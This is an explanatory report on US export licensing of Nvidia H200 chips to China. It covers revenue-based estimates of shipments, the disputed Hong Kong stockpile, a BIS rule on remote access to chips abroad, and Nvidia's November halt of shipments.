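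### How many chips Nvidia sold for $2.4 billion

In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia's Chinese sales of licensed Hopper products for data centers came to $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the same quarter. If the $2.4 billion was all for H200s at $27,000 each, it represents:

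$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

If Nvidia added the 25 percent tariff to its price, each chip would have cost $33,750 and the total would be about 71,000 chips. The unofficial price can't be used for this estimate because the markup goes to resellers.

| | H200s |
|---|---|
| Deliveries, if "several" companies means four with 10,000 each | 40,000 |
| Chips represented by $2.4 billion | 71,000 to 89,000 |
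| Upper end of what Beijing was considering in July | 200,000 |
| Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May 11, at most | 580,000 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 |

The smaller gap, between the deliveries and the revenue, has several ordinary explanations. Nine companies with 10,000 chips each would account for all the revenue, and about ten had American licenses. Lenovo and Foxconn, which had licenses as distributors, may have bought chips they had not yet passed on. Customers may also have owned some of the chips in Hong Kong. "Licensed Hopper data-center products" is also a broader category than the H200, since it could include the H20, another Hopper chip.

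The gap between the revenue and the Hong Kong stock is much harder to explain. Nvidia would have had to charge only $4,000 a chip for $2.4 billion to cover all 600,000. It is also unlikely to have shipped half a million chips outside the quarter. The quarter began on July 27, less than two weeks after Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported. The Reuters story appeared 12 days after the quarter ended.

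Most of the stock may have been unsold. The $2.4 billion would not include chips that Nvidia still owned in a Hong Kong warehouse. Leaving the chips in Nvidia's ownership would suit buyers who didn't want to own chips they couldn't import.

The 25 percent tariff is a problem for this explanation, because it was due when the chips passed through the United States, whether or not anyone had bought them. For the whole stock, it comes to:

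600,000 × $27,000 × 0.25 ≈ $4.1 billion

Nvidia would have paid duty on chips it was not assured of delivering, and the duty would have been far more than it earned from its sales. It might have accepted that if customers had paid large deposits, which do not count as revenue until the customer controls the chips. Without deposits, it would have been a strange risk for a company that had already lost $4.5 billion on the H20.

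It is also possible that the 600,000 figure is wrong. It comes from two unnamed people, while the revenue figure comes from a company that can face legal penalties for misstating its results. The 600,000 figure also slightly exceeds the maximum number of Nvidia chips that BIS could have approved by May 11, although BIS approved more sales in July. If Kessler's description was accurate, nearly all the stock must have arrived in the 115 days between his testimony and the Reuters story, at over 5,000 chips a day. Nvidia later described its exports under the program as "limited shipments", which seems inconsistent with $16 billion worth of chips.

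The number also matches the roughly 600,000 ordinary H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in December 2025. Reuters' sources may have been describing chips that Nvidia had set aside for China, only some of which were in Hong Kong. Smuggling could not have produced a stock this large, because Nvidia sold only 23,000 Hopper chips outside China in the last quarter of 2025.

Trade statistics could settle much of this, since $16 billion of processors going from the United States to Hong Kong in four months would stand out. A large inventory write-down in Nvidia's accounts would stand out too. Until such evidence is available, it is safer to conclude that many H200s were waiting for Beijing's permission than to rely on the exact figure.

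### The reported pressure on licensing staff

The Information reported in November that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to speed up H200 licenses for China, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc, whose outlet had not verified the story.

How serious this is depends on when Kessler intervened. The chair of the Operating Committee can approve a license over another department's objection, so pressing for approval at that stage would be aggressive but within the rules. Issuing the license before the objecting department could appeal would break the rules. Stanciuc's summary does not identify the departments or the licenses, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

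Commerce responded to a related disclosure on November 20, the day after the House Foreign Affairs Committee released its license records. A BIS spokesperson said the records showed a "long track record of transparency with Congress", including about rejections, and that the January rule had added significant security requirements for applicants, as Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports. The statement did not address whether Kessler had pressured his staff.

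The same day, an Nvidia spokesperson said that "the review and licensing process spanned more than half a year" and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. But BIS had already approved sales under 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD by May 11, five months after Trump's announcement. Nvidia may have been counting the time until its first deliveries, or including later approvals. Five months is well over the 90 days that the regulations normally allow, so most of the early licenses were not fast by that standard, regardless of what Kessler did later.

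The report is better evidence about the later delays. If the head of BIS was trying to issue licenses quickly in the summer and autumn, reluctance at the top of the bureau did not keep H200s out of China then. Faster approvals could not have moved the chips already in Hong Kong, and without Beijing's permission they might only have increased the number held there.

### The November rule on data centers abroad

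In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the main legal alternative to buying H200s, which was to rent better chips in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect, on November 19, before the public could comment. The bureau calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" throughout, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

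Chinese companies had needed licenses to own such chips abroad since November 2023. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that this requirement covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if it is located elsewhere. But a Norwegian company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance without an American license.

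Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to such a company. The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world and to both direct and indirect access. It covers companies from Macau and from a group of countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China.

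The regulation sets the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up across all the chips involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In numbers of chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A data center in Norway could therefore rent 300 B200s to ByteDance without a license, but not 400. It could not avoid the limit by splitting the 400 between two linked sites, because the rule adds together data centers that share resources and work as a single system. The limit is low for training large models, which can take many thousands of chips.

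The license requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If a data center buys chips for European customers and later starts renting a significant volume of them to Chinese customers, its owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

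BIS will review applications case by case. This makes renting easier than owning, since a Chinese company that wants its own H200s in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The difference makes some sense, because a foreign owner can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, and American officials can usually get more cooperation from a data center in Norway than from one in China.

The customer checks are also simpler than those in the draft license for ByteDance. Data centers and exporters must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, but they mainly need to find out whether a customer belongs to a Chinese group. That is much easier than finding out whether a Chinese company works for the army.

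The largest exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which social media companies and online retailers, for example, use to choose what to show people. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest, for TikTok, and could presumably keep renting chips abroad for it. The same chips can train language models, so a data center operator would need a way to know what its customer is running. This was also one of the hardest parts of the ByteDance license dispute.

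The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. BIS also tightened the checks on chip designers who use foreign factories, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced and that dated from the last days of the Biden administration.

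The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributed the rule, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it. An agency rarely announces that others wrote its regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just complained publicly about Commerce's delay in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible diversion of chips. Commerce was apparently losing some of its control over chip policy, though it still issued the H200 licenses.

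The rule did not revoke those licenses or change the January policy on sales to China. If anything, it should have made H200s in China more attractive to Chinese companies that could no longer count on renting Blackwell chips in Norway or Malaysia. Beijing would then give up more by keeping H200s out.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on an earnings call that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-center products to China and that its revenue forecast included no revenue from them. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, AsiaOne reported.

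No published change in American policy required Nvidia to stop shipments. A company spokesperson said on November 20 that shipments had ended despite the existing approvals. The same day, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits. BIS still described the January rule as the basis for its licensing. The government may have privately asked Nvidia to stop, but there is no public evidence that it did.

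Beijing's import limits would have given Nvidia a good commercial reason to stop shipping, since sending more H200s made little sense if hundreds of thousands were already in Hong Kong and customers could not import them. But those limits had been in place all year, and Nvidia had just sold more licensed chips to China than in any earlier quarter of the H200 program. The limits could explain a pause while customers waited for permits, but they less easily explain why Nvidia would announce that it had stopped altogether, unless Beijing had recently told companies to expect no more permits.

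Political pressure in Washington is the other likely reason. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, came closest to explaining the end of shipments when he said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He was speaking about the market in general, and his remark does not establish why the H200 shipments ended. The board had also set up a committee on national security. Congress was preparing to tighten the controls and to question the company about its Chinese customers, so any further shipment could have led to a hearing.

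The two reasons are compatible, since Nvidia would have found it easier to give up politically awkward sales if Beijing was keeping them small anyway. This is an inference from the timing, and Nvidia has not confirmed either part of it.

The halt left few destinations for the chips held in Hong Kong. License applications to send them to Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere would still face a presumption of denial. The November rule also requires a license to move them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company. Customers who already owned H200s in Hong Kong could still hope for import permits from Beijing, since Kress had spoken only of Nvidia's own shipments. New sales faced a further obstacle by early December, when congressional leaders agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the annual defense bill. The version Mast introduced would cancel the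 existing licenses, so Nvidia might have to apply again to resume sales.
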